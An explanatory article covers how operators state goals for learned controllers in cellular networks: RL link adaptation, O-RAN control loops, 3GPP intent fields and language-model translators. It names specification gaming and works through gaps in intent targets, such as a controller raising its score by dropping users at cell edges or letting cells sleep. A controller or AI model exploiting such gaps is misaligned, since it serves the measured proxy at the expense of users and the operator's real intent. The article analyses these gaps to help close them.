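# How operators specify and verify objectives for autonomous AI controllers in cellular networks

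## Cellular networks and the controllers that learn to run them

A cellular network connects phones and other devices by radio through base stations, each serving one or more small areas called cells. The base stations and their control software form the radio access network (RAN). Spectrum is scarce, devices move, and the signal between a phone and a base station can change within milliseconds, so the RAN must constantly adjust who transmits, on which frequencies, at what power and how fast. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. Operators increasingly prefer to state an intent, meaning what the network should achieve, and leave the settings to software that learns them from data. Such software maximises a number, so somebody has to translate the operator's intent into that number without losing anything important.

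### What a base station decides

In the 5G system description from the European standards body ETSI (2025), the base station manages its radio resources by controlling radio connections, admitting or refusing new ones, sharing capacity among devices and moving them between cells.

To share a frequency band among devices, a cellular network divides the band into narrow subcarriers and time into slots of a millisecond or less. Twelve adjacent subcarriers make a resource block, and in every slot the scheduler, a program in the base station, assigns blocks to devices. A common rule, proportional fair scheduling, favours devices whose current channel quality is high relative to the service they have recently received. An operator can also reserve blocks for a slice, a share of the network with its own requirements. Experiments typically use three slices: one for video and browsing, one for sensors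 and other machines, and one for traffic that cannot tolerate delay.

Raising a cell's transmit power helps the devices in that cell but adds interference in neighbouring cells. The base station also adjusts the phones' transmit power by sending them commands. Handover, the transfer of a moving phone from one cell to another, must happen before the connection breaks, but not so readily that the phone bounces back and forth. At quiet times, an operator can save electricity by putting lightly used cells to sleep, provided the remaining cells can carry the traffic. These decisions are made on very different timescales. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned control, places scheduling at milliseconds, handover at milliseconds to seconds, and cell sleep at minutes to hours.

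### Link adaptation and the error rate

The base station also chooses how densely to pack data into each transmission, which is called link adaptation. Denser packing carries more bits per resource block but needs a cleaner signal at the receiver. The base station chooses from a numbered list of typically 28 modulation and coding schemes (MCSs), each of which sets how many bits a radio symbol carries and how much of the capacity goes to error protection.

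*From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange for data travelling to a phone. The phone measures a known signal from the base station, reduces the result to a 4-bit quality score and reports it. The base station looks up an MCS for that score and sends a block of data. The phone uses a checksum to test whether it decoded the block correctly, then replies with a single bit, either an acknowledgement (ACK) for success or a negative acknowledgement (NACK) for failure. After a NACK, the base station sends the block again, normally with the same MCS and at most three times. A repeat is more likely to succeed than the first attempt because the phone can combine the new copy with the damaged one. The share of blocks that the receiver fails to decode is the block error rate (BLER). Many networks aim for a BLER of 10%, because sending everything slowly enough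 to avoid all failures would take longer than repeating an occasional block.

The quality score is coarse and already out of date when it arrives. Base stations therefore run a second loop, outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), which adds a correction to the estimated signal quality before the lookup. Each ACK raises the correction by a small step u, and each NACK lowers it by a larger step d. The correction stops drifting when rises and falls cancel on average. If a share ε of the blocks fails, this happens at (1 − ε)·u = ε·d, which gives

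ε = u / (u + d).

*LOLLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses default steps of 0.1 and 1.0 decibels, so the loop settles at an error rate of 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The operator's tolerance for errors is thus set by the ratio between the two step sizes.

The scheme needs little computation and is robust, but it has well-known weaknesses. It gets only one bit of feedback per transmission. Small steps follow a changing channel too slowly, while large ones make the correction oscillate around its proper value. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) adds that slow convergence hurts most when traffic comes in bursts. The fixed target is also a problem because no single BLER suits every environment and service. You et al. cite earlier work in which the BLER that maximises throughput ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the environment, and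 services that need very high reliability require less than 1%.

### Control loops in O-RAN

Vendors have traditionally sold the base station as a closed system, with rules like these built in. The O-RAN architecture, developed by an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, splits the base station into a radio unit next to the antenna, a distributed unit that does the scheduling and most of the fast signal processing, and a central unit that manages connections. Open interfaces link the parts, so one company's software can control another's equipment.

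That software runs on two platforms, the RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). In ETSI's March 2026 architecture description, the non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's management system and hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC sits closer to the base stations and hosts xApps. Researchers have proposed a faster kind of application, the dApp, which runs inside the base station.

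| Application | Where it runs | Control loop | What it sees | How it acts | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Above 1 s | Aggregated measurements over O1 | A1 policies, configuration over O1 | Long-term capacity plans, slice guarantees |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Reports over E2, guidance over A1 | Control messages over E2 | Slice shares, handover, traffic steering |
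| dApp | Central or distributed unit | Below 10 ms | Per-slot radio data inside the base station | Directly in the unit | Scheduling, link adaptation |

O1, the management interface, carries configuration and fault reports as well as bulk performance data, which operators can store and later use for training. A1 connects the two RICs. According to *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023), it carries policies, background information that helps xApps decide, and trained models down to the near-real-time RIC. Feedback on the policies goes back up. E2 links the near-real-time RIC to the base stations and closes the faster control loop. An xApp subscribes to a base station, receives regular reports of key performance indicators (KPIs) such as throughput and queue length, and replies with control messages.

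The control loops are nested, and a slower loop usually influences a faster one without replacing it. For example, Lu and colleagues describe xDiff, an xApp that gives each combination of distributed unit, phone and resource block a preference between −1 and 1. The scheduler in the distributed unit mixes these preferences into its own proportional fair ranking and then assigns the blocks. Explaining why a particular phone got poor service would require examining both the xApp and the scheduler, and possibly another xApp if it was changing the same setting in the opposite direction.

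Control below 10 milliseconds is less settled. Lu and colleagues note that current O-RAN specifications do not yet treat dApps as a normative tier. However, *Bringing dApps to OCUDU* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Aerial software and the Radisys base-station software both support dApps and E3, the interface proposed for them. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko, 2026) describes an open platform on which a dApp can advise the scheduler within 100 microseconds. The ordinary scheduler computes its decision first, and that decision stands if the advice comes late or breaks the operator's rules.

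### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, software improves its decisions by trying them and receiving a score. You et al. built a reinforcement learning controller for link adaptation and ran it in a laboratory on a 4G base station made from software-defined radios, so their design can serve as an example for introducing the vocabulary.

The *state* is what the controller knows when it decides. Here it is a short history of quality scores, the changes between them, the MCS choices made and the ACKs or NACKs that followed. The *action* is the choice of an MCS from 0 to 27. The *reward* is the score for that choice. If the block contains B units of data, occupies k resource blocks and is on attempt number n, the controller earns

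B / (n·k) after an ACK, and −n / k after a NACK.

A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

J = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the *discount factor*, sets how much the future counts. The team used γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead carries about a third of its face value. Their controller holds its policy in a neural network that estimates, for each of the 28 actions, the discounted total that would follow, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. During training the network nudges each estimate towards the reward that arrived plus γ times the best estimate for the next state.

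Retransmission eventually delivers most blocks, even those sent with an MCS that is far too high, so a reward that counted every delivery as a full success would teach the controller to choose high values blindly. Dividing by n means that a block delivered on its third attempt receives a third of the reward it would have received on its first, and the two failed attempts also incur penalties.

When the team carried the receiving device around the laboratory, the learned controller delivered about 70% more throughput than OLLA. Its BLER averaged 0.14, against 0.10 for OLLA. The controller was working as designed, since its reward included no 10% BLER target and it traded errors for speed at the rate its designers had set. The 70% figure may overstate its advantage, because the team chose the OLLA step size that worked best with the device standing still and kept it for the moving test, where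 a larger step might have done better. With the device at rest, the learned controller was only slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues, who trained their controller under an explicit BLER limit, report gains of 15% to 92% over OLLA, all in simulation.

Engineers have reasons beyond such figures to try reinforcement learning. Many RAN decisions have effects later and elsewhere: a handover adds load to the next cell, and a sleeping cell shifts its traffic to its neighbours. Nobody can supply a list of correct decisions for a program to copy, and the radio channel is hard to model mathematically. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) attributes this difficulty to user movement, bursty traffic and differences between handsets, among other things. Reinforcement learning needs neither the list nor a complete model, but it does need a great deal of trial and error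 and good information about the network. That information is often missing because an xApp receives only measurements that have been sampled, averaged and delayed on their way over E2.

### Why training mostly happens away from live networks

Trial and error means deliberately making some bad choices, which on a working network could slow or drop people's connections and breach a service level agreement (SLA), an operator's promise of service quality to a customer. Bonati, Polese and colleagues (2022) report in *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* that the O-RAN specifications require developers to train any learned model offline, then validate and test it. Developers may then fine-tune it on the live network.

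Their own xApp followed this sequence. It sets the number of resource blocks and the scheduling rule for each of three slices, and it was trained on almost 8 gigabytes of data collected on Colosseum, a large hardware emulator of radio channels. The team then used it on the same emulator to control seven base stations with 42 users. It handled a traffic pattern absent from its training data, and it performed markedly better after further training online. The offline version had therefore performed well below what was possible, even though its training data came from the same emulator.

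The loss can grow when a controller moves from a simulator to real equipment. Lu and colleagues define this sim-to-real gap as

Δ = J_real(best policy for the real network) − J_real(best policy for the simulator),

with both policies running on the real network. The gap is never negative, and nobody can compute it exactly, because the best policy for the real network is unknown. Engineers compare with the strongest controller they have instead. To narrow the gap they vary the simulator's conditions during training, or calibrate it with field measurements, as in a digital twin, a simulation that measurements from the real network keep up to date.

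Training on an operator's historical logs avoids the need for a simulator, but the logs cover only the actions the old controller took. A neural network has to estimate the value of any other action without data, and its estimate may be far too high. Repeated updates then compound the error.

Live training is possible on a small scale. You et al. let their controller learn while it was transmitting. One training step took about 6 milliseconds, but the base station needed a new MCS every millisecond, so the team moved training into a separate program that periodically sends updated parameters to the one choosing the MCS. If no decision arrives within half a millisecond, the base station reuses the previous MCS.

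### Three questions about any such controller

Poor service from a learned controller can have quite different causes, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

The objective an operator specifies may not match what it wants. For the delay-sensitive slice, Bonati and colleagues trained their xApp to keep data queues short, as a proxy for low latency. A short queue usually means a short wait, but it can also mean that the phones have little to send, and queue length does not measure delays elsewhere in the network. The 10% BLER target is also a proxy, for good throughput at tolerable reliability. More training does not fix a poor proxy, and it may help a controller find ways to score well without serving the operator's purpose, a failure that researchers call specification gaming.

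A controller may fail to pursue its goal as written, even when the goal is sound, because the simulator differed from the real network or because training stopped too early. Writing a requirement as an explicit limit does not remove this risk. Lu and colleagues point out that a common family of methods for training under limits guarantees those limits only on average and only after training has converged, so policies from earlier in training can break them.

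Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues argue in *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025) that explaining a controller's decisions does not by itself ensure that they serve operational goals such as SLAs or fairness between users. They call for verification, which tests the controller against stated properties. Verifying a reinforcement learning controller is hard because each decision changes the conditions for the next one, so the number of cases to consider multiplies with every step. The slicing controller in their study acts every 250 milliseconds, or 14,400 times an hour. Verification is also only as good as the property it tests. If the property is a limit on queue length, a controller that keeps the queue below the limit passes, regardless of the delay customers experience.

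## How an operator states a goal

*How to leverage intent-based automation with AI/ML for 5G RAN*, a 2023 blog post by the equipment maker Ericsson, calls the settings that operators load by hand "golden parameters". Many of them affect more than one KPI, so a change that improves one KPI can worsen another in ways that are hard to foresee. An intent spares the operator this tuning, but the outcome then depends on how well the operator describes the result it wants.

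### What counts as an intent

The main standard for intents in mobile networks is TS 28.312, written by 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies behind 4G and 5G. ETSI published the April 2026 version as *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). In this standard, an intent consists of expectations, "including requirements, goals and constraints", and does not specify how to meet them.

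3GPP distinguishes intents from two older ideas, rules and policies. *Intent Driven Management* (Xu, Scott and Mwanje, 2023), written on behalf of the responsible working group, explains that a rule gives explicit logic to execute, and a policy pairs an action with the condition that triggers it. For example, "When average throughput falls below a threshold, take these steps" is a policy, while "Keep average throughput in this area above the threshold" is an intent. A person should be able to read an intent, a machine should be able to interpret it without ambiguity, and network data must be sufficient to measure whether it is met.

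The Ericsson post quotes a nearly identical definition from the TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers. This definition adds that an intent is a formal specification of *all* expectations, which is a demanding requirement because few people can list everything they expect of a network.

*Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as operational goals and outcomes stated without the means of reaching them. It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, and the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, has not endorsed it. Some of its examples are looser than 3GPP would accept. One is to take extra measurements whenever delay fluctuates significantly, with "significantly" deliberately left undefined. Another is to maximise network utilisation, even if this lowers service quality, unless quality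 has fallen 20% or more below its historical mean. This second goal states how to trade utilisation against quality, which is harder to do in the 3GPP format. The document also allows for a dialogue in which the system asks the operator to clarify a request.

### Who sends an intent to whom

3GPP describes a chain in which each party sends an intent to the next. A customer sends an intent to a communication service provider, for example to connect a group of vehicles for a certain time. The service provider sends one to a network operator, perhaps for a network service that supports 500 vehicles at once along a particular highway. The operator sends its equipment provider an intent about coverage and throughput in an area. One company can hold more than one of these roles. The standard calls the two ends of each exchange "consumer" and "producer", but "sender" and "handler" are easier to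 follow.

The TM Forum arranges the same idea by layers of a company's operations. Ericsson's *Intent-driven networks is a key step in the journey to autonomous networks* describes intent management functions in the business, service and resource layers. Each function can handle intents from above and own the intents it sends below. In Ericsson's example, a customer buys a connection for driving cars remotely, with at least 7 Mbps from the car and a one-way delay of at most 50 milliseconds. The intent that reaches the RAN has a delay limit of 40 milliseconds, which leaves 10 for the rest of the network. If the rest of the network takes 15 milliseconds, the customer's video can arrive late even though the RAN meets its intent.

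The two schemes can work together. Xu and colleagues report that 3GPP has studied how to convert customer intents from the TM Forum's format into its own for the next stage.

The remote-driving intent is a service intent, which starts with a customer's order and is translated by each layer below. An operational intent starts with the operator. Ericsson's example is energy saving, which the operator can define directly at the resource layer. A customer who was promised a certain delay can complain if the network misses it, and the operator has a financial reason to watch for breaches. No one outside the company ordered the energy saving, so the intent accounts for people who get worse service as a result, such as phone users on a thinly covered street at 3 a.m., only if the operator includes them.

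### An overnight energy intent, field by field

Suppose an operator wants to minimise energy use in an area between midnight and 5 a.m. while at least 95% of users get 5 Mbps. The following example closely approximates this goal using targets that 3GPP has standardised.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | FULFILMENT_WITHOUT_NEGOTIATION (default) | Carry this out without offering alternatives |
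| Priority | 6 | 1 is highest, 100 is lowest |
| Expectation verb | ENSURE | Keep performance at a stated level |
| Object | RAN_SUBNETWORK | The radio network |
| Object context | coverageAreaPolygon, IS_ALL_OF, corner coordinates | Only inside this area |
| Target 1 | lowDLRANUEThptRatio, IS_LESS_THAN, 5 | Fewer than 5% of cells have slow downloads |
| Context of target 1 | lowDLRANUEThptThreshold, IS_LESS_THAN, 5 | "Slow" means below 5 Mbps |
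| Target 2 | rANEnergyConsumption, IS_LESS_THAN, 1000 | Energy use stays below a ceiling |
| Preference weights | 0 for both targets (default) | No preference stated |
| Expectation context | schedulingTime, IS_ALL_OF, daily 00:00–05:00 | Only during these hours |
| Observation period | 60 | Assess the result every 60 seconds |
| Implicit-intent discovery | FALSE (default) | Do not look for unstated wishes |

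An intent contains one or more expectations, each with a verb and an object. The verbs include DELIVER, for setting up a new network or service, and MAINTAIN, for work such as a software upgrade. The object can be one named network or everything that matches a set of filters, such as area, cells, frequency band and radio generation.

A target has a name, a condition and a value. A context has the same form but describes circumstances. In an example from ETSI, the target is to keep radio link failures below 2%, and the context is load above 50%. If the sender enters the load as a second target, the handler could interpret it as an instruction to keep the load above 50%. Contexts can apply to a whole intent, an expectation, an object or a single target. When there are several contexts, the sender can require all of them, exactly one or any of them.

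### What the format leaves open

The throughput target doesn't match what the operator wants, because it counts cells instead of users. ETSI's description of the use case refers to the percentage of users with low throughput, but the definition of the field divides the number of slow cells by the total number of cells. If the handler judges each cell by its average, a cell where half the users get 2 Mbps and half get 10 Mbps averages 6 Mbps and passes. If every cell in the area were like that, the network would meet the target with half its users below 5 Mbps. The target can also be too strict. In an area of 20 cells or fewer, one slow cell is at least 5% of the total and breaks the target, even if it serves only two phones.

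Sleeping cells also complicate the count because, on a literal reading of the target, they stay in the total but can never be slow. If 60 of 100 cells are asleep and 4 of the other 40 are slow, the ratio is 4% and the network meets the target, even though 10% of the working cells are slow.

3GPP has a separate expectation for radio services. It includes a throughput target per device, but that target has no percentage, and the expectation has no energy target. So "95% of users" has no exact equivalent among these standard targets. A vendor can add its own target, but another vendor's handler may not recognise it. In its 2023 post, Ericsson argued that RAN targets need to refer to a percentile of users. The post's own example sets a target of 25 Mbps for 90% of home-broadband users, but a few paragraphs later the figure is 95%. A program would probably use whichever figure it received, without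 asking about the discrepancy as a person would.

An operator cannot state "minimise" as a goal either, because the energy condition is always "less than" and they have to supply a ceiling. The 1000 in the table comes from ETSI's energy-saving example, and a handler that uses 999 has fulfilled the target. According to ETSI's accompanying text, the handler should save as much energy as it can while protecting service, but no entry in the table requires this. A separate target for energy efficiency, in bits per joule, does not help much, because efficiency can rise with traffic even if energy use does not fall.

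Whether a cell meets a 5 Mbps minimum can depend on the period over which its throughput is averaged. A cell that delivers nothing for one hour of a five-hour night and 6.25 Mbps for the other four averages exactly 5 Mbps over the night, so it meets the target. If throughput is averaged over each minute instead, the same cell misses the target for a full hour. The sender can set this observation period; otherwise, the handler chooses it. Even if the period is fixed at one minute, no entry in the table limits how many of the night's 300 periods may fail.

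The sender can restrict an intent to certain slices or classes of traffic, but this does not determine how to count a phone that loses its signal when a cell goes to sleep. Such a phone produces no throughput measurement, so it is left out of the statistics instead of counting as slow. The Ericsson post asks whether the network should disconnect users at the edge of a cell when it cannot serve everyone. Under the overnight intent, disconnecting them could improve the score. The operator could add a coverage target to protect these users, but the standard target, for weak signal, also counts cells rather than users.

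A network may be able to meet both targets on a quiet night but not when a football match runs late. The format has several ways to set priorities, and they do not fit together well. Targets are listed in order of importance, and each also has a preference weight from 0 to 10. The default weight is 0, which ETSI defines to mean that the target is "considered optional". An operator who lists throughput first and leaves its weight at the default therefore marks it as both most important and optional, and the field definitions do not specify which field takes precedence. A separate priority number ranks whole intents, but only those from the same sender. Its default is 1, the highest, so any intent sent without a priority is ranked first. 3GPP leaves it to each implementation to rank intents from different senders.

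A ranking also cannot express how much of one objective the operator would give up for another. It does not distinguish losing 1% of users to save a third of the energy from losing 10% to save a little. This gap matters more because some controllers automatically relax a target they cannot meet.

**Side effects.** The overnight intent does not mention upload speed, delay, dropped calls, coverage, or energy use just outside the area, where neighbouring cells may use more energy to carry the traffic of sleeping ones. Nor does it require the cells to be awake and ready at 5 a.m. ETSI acknowledges this problem and gives a simpler example. If a sender asks only for a 20% cut in energy use, two solutions may both fulfil the intent even though one shrinks coverage and the other reduces the number of users the network can serve.

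### What the handler reports back

When an intent arrives, the handler can check whether it is feasible before acting on it. If it is infeasible, the handler reports the targets at fault and a reason. The standard allows two reasons: the sender expressed the intent in an invalid way, or the intent conflicts with another one. Neither reason fits well when a target exceeds the network's capacity.

Two targets conflict when working towards one makes the other worse. A conflict report states whether the conflict is between two targets within one expectation, two expectations within one intent, or two separate intents. The handler names the conflicting parts and can recommend that the sender modify or delete the intent. It may also suspend the intent while the conflict lasts.

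Fulfilment reports mark the intent, each expectation and each target as fulfilled or not, and can include the value achieved. If a fulfilled intent later stops being fulfilled, its state changes to "degraded". A sender can ask for a report at set times or when a value crosses a threshold.

ETSI's sample report on an energy-saving intent shows how these parts interact. Energy use is 900 against a ceiling of 1000, so the handler marks that target fulfilled. Download throughput on 5G is 200 against a required 300, so that target fails. The report lists the two targets as conflicting and marks the whole intent as suspended, yet its feasibility result is "feasible". Passing the feasibility check evidently does not guarantee that the network can meet every target at once. The sample also marks upload throughput as fulfilled at 100, although the matching intent requires *more* than 100. This is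 probably an oversight in an illustration, but two vendors could implement such a boundary case differently.

ETSI states that the fulfilment status is the handler's judgement of its own work and that the sender may reach a different one. The sender can request further details, such as which base stations the handler changed, but the standard leaves the content and format of those details to the vendor.

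### Negotiating the gaps

In 2023, Xu and colleagues listed intent reports, conflict handling and feasibility checks as the features being prepared for Release 18. The current release, Release 19, contains several mechanisms that were not on that list, and they address some of the gaps above.

In *exploration*, the sender asks what the network could achieve before committing to a target. The handler may run simulations, but it leaves the network unchanged. For the overnight intent, it could return one combination with lower energy use and slower downloads, and another with higher energy use and faster downloads. The operator would then not have to guess what the network can achieve.

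In *negotiation*, the handler lists possible outcomes along with their expected effects, such as which cells it would put to sleep. The sender picks one, or scores each from 0 to 100. The handler reports effects on the same sender's other intents but not on those of other senders, because senders are not supposed to know about each other's intents. An energy team could therefore approve an option without learning that it harms a service another company has requested.

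*Implicit intents* are an optional feature that is off until the sender switches it on. The handler then uses past intents and the state of the network to suggest expectations that the sender may have forgotten. In ETSI's example, a request to cut energy use at base stations does not mention coverage or the number of users, and the sender can add these targets after the handler suggests them. However, a handler that learns from past intents may miss a concern that no one has raised before.

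*Utility functions* describe how much the sender values different results. Ericsson argues that thresholds alone give a network no way to tell a near miss from a bad failure, or to decide where spare capacity would do the most good. Consider a made-up function for the overnight intent,

U = 0.8·S + 0.2·E,

where S is the percentage of users who get 5 Mbps and E is the percentage of energy saved. An option with S = 96 and E = 20 scores 80.8. One with S = 90 and E = 50 scores 82 and wins, even though it breaks the 95% requirement. Under 3GPP's scheme the function accompanies the targets and does not replace them, but somebody still has to decide whether a higher score can justify missing one. The choice of functions also depends on the vendor, so the same preferences may not carry over from one supplier's equipment to another's.

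These additions are in Release 19 of the specification, which covers LTE and 5G. 3GPP has assigned its 6G studies to Release 20 and its first 6G specifications to Release 21, so the negotiation features are at most groundwork for 6G. They are also unfinished. According to notes in the April 2026 version, "outcome" still needs a clearer definition, and how a handler should report the relative impact of each outcome needs further study.

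### From an intent to an A1 policy

Ericsson notes that the handler for RAN intents in an O-RAN network may be an rApp. The rApp keeps the intent and sends down narrower instructions as configuration over O1, such as permission for a cell to sleep, and as A1 policies for xApps.

An A1 policy is a declarative statement that guides the near-real-time RIC towards the operator's goal. The name is confusing because 3GPP uses "policy" to mean a condition paired with an action. An A1 policy has a scope, which can be a device, a group of devices, a slice or a cell, and one or more statements that apply to it. A statement can specify an objective, such as a bit rate, or a resource preference, such as which cells to prefer or avoid.

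Suppose the rApp decides shortly after midnight to put cell 12 to sleep. It could send a traffic-steering xApp a policy for the phones in the broadband slice. The policy would mark cell 12 as a cell to avoid and cells 7 and 9 as preferred. A second policy could set an objective of 5 Mbps for the same phones. The xApp would move phones out of cell 12 over the following seconds.

These two policies do not contain the energy ceiling, the 95% or the 5 a.m. deadline, so the rApp has to withdraw them when the night ends. If cells 7 and 9 become congested, the xApp cannot judge whether waking cell 12 would be worth the electricity, so the rApp has to make that decision. The status returned over A1 shows whether a policy is in force, but the rApp has to check the performance data it receives over O1 to find out whether the users got their 5 Mbps.

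## From a sentence to machine-readable targets

Whoever fills in a standard intent has to know both the network and the format. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, lets an operator start from an ordinary sentence instead. The sentence usually leaves some fields open, so the model has to fill them with guesses, and the operator can't tell from the formatting which guesses are wrong.

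### Ericsson's optimization template

Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe a translator developed at Ericsson. A small language model turns the operator's sentence into an optimization template, a structured file with one quantity to improve and a list of limits to respect. In mathematical terms, the template asks the network to

maximise k₀(x), subject to kᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ or kᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ for each limit i,

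where x stands for the available choices, each k is a KPI summarised in a stated way, and each b is a threshold. A separate program, the optimizer, reads the template and steers a controller accordingly. It never receives the sentence, so the controller cannot act on anything the template leaves out.

The objective block names the KPI and its unit, whether to maximise or minimise it, how to summarise the measurements (for example, as a mean or percentile), and whether to measure it per user, per cell or at some other level. Each entry in the constraints block has similar fields, plus a comparison and a threshold. The metadata block records who or what created the template, the time window for judging results, and any later changes. Nine months later, *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (Demirel, Wang and Soldati, 2026) listed requirements as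 a separate block and added the owner, priority and validity period to the metadata. The February schema has no requirements block, and the sample templates in both papers list a minimum data rate as a constraint.

The preprint gives four examples of how a phrase fills the fields:

| Operator's phrase | KPI | Summary | Measured per | Goal or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise mean cell throughput | Throughput (Mbps) | Mean | Cell | Maximise |
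| Minimum user rate above 7 Mbps | Throughput (Mbps) | Minimum | User | At least 7 |
| Mean BLER of users below 10% | BLER (%) | Mean | User | At most 10 |
| 95th-percentile user latency below 10 ms | Latency (ms) | 95th percentile | User | At most 10 |

These phrases are close to the field names. The overnight intent, in which at least 95% of users should get 5 Mbps, is harder to translate. The correct constraint is a 5th-percentile speed of at least 5 Mbps, because up to 5% of users may fall below that speed. If a model turns "95%" into "95th percentile", the network meets the constraint as soon as the fastest 5% of users reach 5 Mbps.

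Before outputting a template, Ericsson's translator checks that every KPI has a unit and a summary, that the comparison suits the KPI (a minimum for throughput, a maximum for latency), and that the threshold is plausible. The mistaken constraint passes all these checks.

### Valid templates and correct ones

To train the translator, Demirel and colleagues first generated 30,000 templates, each with one objective and up to three constraints. They paired each template with three differently worded sentences, which gave 90,000 examples. The wording ranged from operators' jargon and formal 3GPP language to casual requests and terse commands. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on these examples. They compared the fine-tuned model with the unmodified one on 1,000 held-out sentences, counting a template as correct only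 if its objective and all its constraints matched the expected ones.

Both versions always produced templates in a valid format, but the unmodified model usually got the content wrong. Of its 1,000 templates, 45.0% had the right objective, 21.5% had the right set of constraints, and 11.3% were entirely correct. After fine-tuning, the model got every objective right, and 98% of its templates were entirely correct.

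Some of the unmodified model's errors were plausible choices that broke Ericsson's conventions, such as using a different percentile, so the 11.3% figure probably understates how well it interpreted the sentences. The optimizer would still have acted on the wrong values. Of the fine-tuned model's 20 faulty templates, ten had the wrong scope, the field that specifies whether a target applies to each user or to each cell. Five contained an extra constraint, and four were missing one.

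The 98% figure applies to sentences much like those in the training data. Each template came with three wordings, so if the team split the data by sentence, many test sentences were close variants of training sentences. The data also covers only seven KPIs, which measure speed, delay, errors or spectral efficiency but not energy, and only percentiles from the 25th to the 99th. Both parts of the overnight intent therefore fall outside what the model was trained on.

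In the November article, Demirel and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,000 synthetic intents. All its templates were valid, and 92.0% were correct. Translations took an average of 2.98 seconds each on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The article does not state whether the team fine-tuned this model, so the lower score is not evidence that newer models translate worse. At 92% accuracy, an operator issuing ten intents a day would get at least one faulty template on more than half of days, if errors are independent.

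### Translation and the one-second deadline

Three seconds exceeds the one-second limit of the near-real-time RIC. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, tested how much this matters and how accurately several models write A1 policies. For each of 300 test cases, they first chose the correct policy, then had a language model write a sentence expressing it. They kept the case only if a second model could recover the policy from the sentence and a table of network measurements.

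Half the sentences name a group of cells. The others refer to the state of the network, such as its most loaded cells, so the model has to use the measurements to work out which of four groups to act on. The results below are for tables listing 57 network cells, except in the last column, which pools all table sizes and data qualities. Jev-1.13.0 is a decision model, which picks each field from a list of permitted values, while the other models write the policy as text.

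| Model | Valid format | Whole policy correct | Right group, fresh data | Right group, contradictory data | Meets 1 s deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 100% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 66.7% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 6.7% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 100% |

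The first two result columns use fresh data. Qwen3.5-4B always followed the format but chose the right group only slightly more often than random guessing would (25%). In the contradictory tables, two sources disagreed about the same cell, and a written rule specified which to trust. Even strong models often chose the wrong group there, so a clear sentence can still produce a wrong policy.

On a small test network with a software base station, the median translation time ranged from 0.29 to 2.35 seconds across models. Sending the policy over A1 and the command over E2 added only about 20 milliseconds. However, the O-RAN specifications provide no way to send an intent directly to the near-real-time RIC. Intents normally go through an rApp, where the one-second deadline does not apply.

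The team also simulated 21 cells receiving a new intent about every three seconds. Applying each correct policy after 5 seconds instead of 0.1 raised SLA violations in the affected traffic by 3.9 percentage points. Translation errors by GLM-5.3-Flash added 2.1 points. These small differences should be treated with caution because each figure comes from a single simulated run, and delay measurably worsened results for the fastest model but not for several slower ones. Slow translation causes a clearer problem when intents arrive quickly. At two per second, requests to Qwen3.8-Flash piled up, and one in twenty waited more than 20 seconds.

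Li, Wang and colleagues also let each model set the priorities of every cell directly, once a second. This did not clearly reduce SLA violations compared with translating the intent once and leaving the adjustments to an ordinary numerical xApp, and it did clearly worse in five of 28 comparisons.

### A1GENT: a model plans and fixed code limits it

*Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents A1GENT, which divides the work similarly. An rApp with a language model compiles the operator's goal into A1 policies for three xApps, which manage user experience, load and energy. The policies are typed, meaning that each xApp declares in advance which fields it accepts and the rApp can only supply values for those fields.

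The model first chooses a general approach, such as putting user experience first, and then turns competing goals into numbers. The download target, for example, is

target = 0.3 + w·(0.8 − 0.3) Mbps,

where w is the weight on user experience. A weight of 0.6 gives a target of 0.6 Mbps. If w runs from 0 to 1, the target cannot exceed 0.8 Mbps, however strongly the operator asks for protection. The engineers who chose this range have therefore already decided part of what the operator's words can mean.

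If the model responds too late, a fixed rule supplies the values, and if no new policy arrives, the xApps continue with the last one. Other code limits the xApps' actions by keeping the handover offset between −6 and 6 decibels, enforcing waiting times between repeated actions, and capping the number of changes in a given period.

When the xApps propose actions, a merger removes duplicates for the same phone or cell and applies a fixed priority order of energy, then user experience, then load. The same proposals always give the same result, so engineers can reproduce a decision afterwards. But the order does not change with the operator's goal. During the simulated emergency, energy still ranked first even though the operator wanted to protect vulnerable users. Clashes may be rare because the energy xApp looks mainly for idle cells.

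The language model also influences execution more than this division suggests. In the published algorithm, the energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep if either the cell passes an idleness test or the model recommends it. The fixed limits still apply, but they do not require the cell to be idle.

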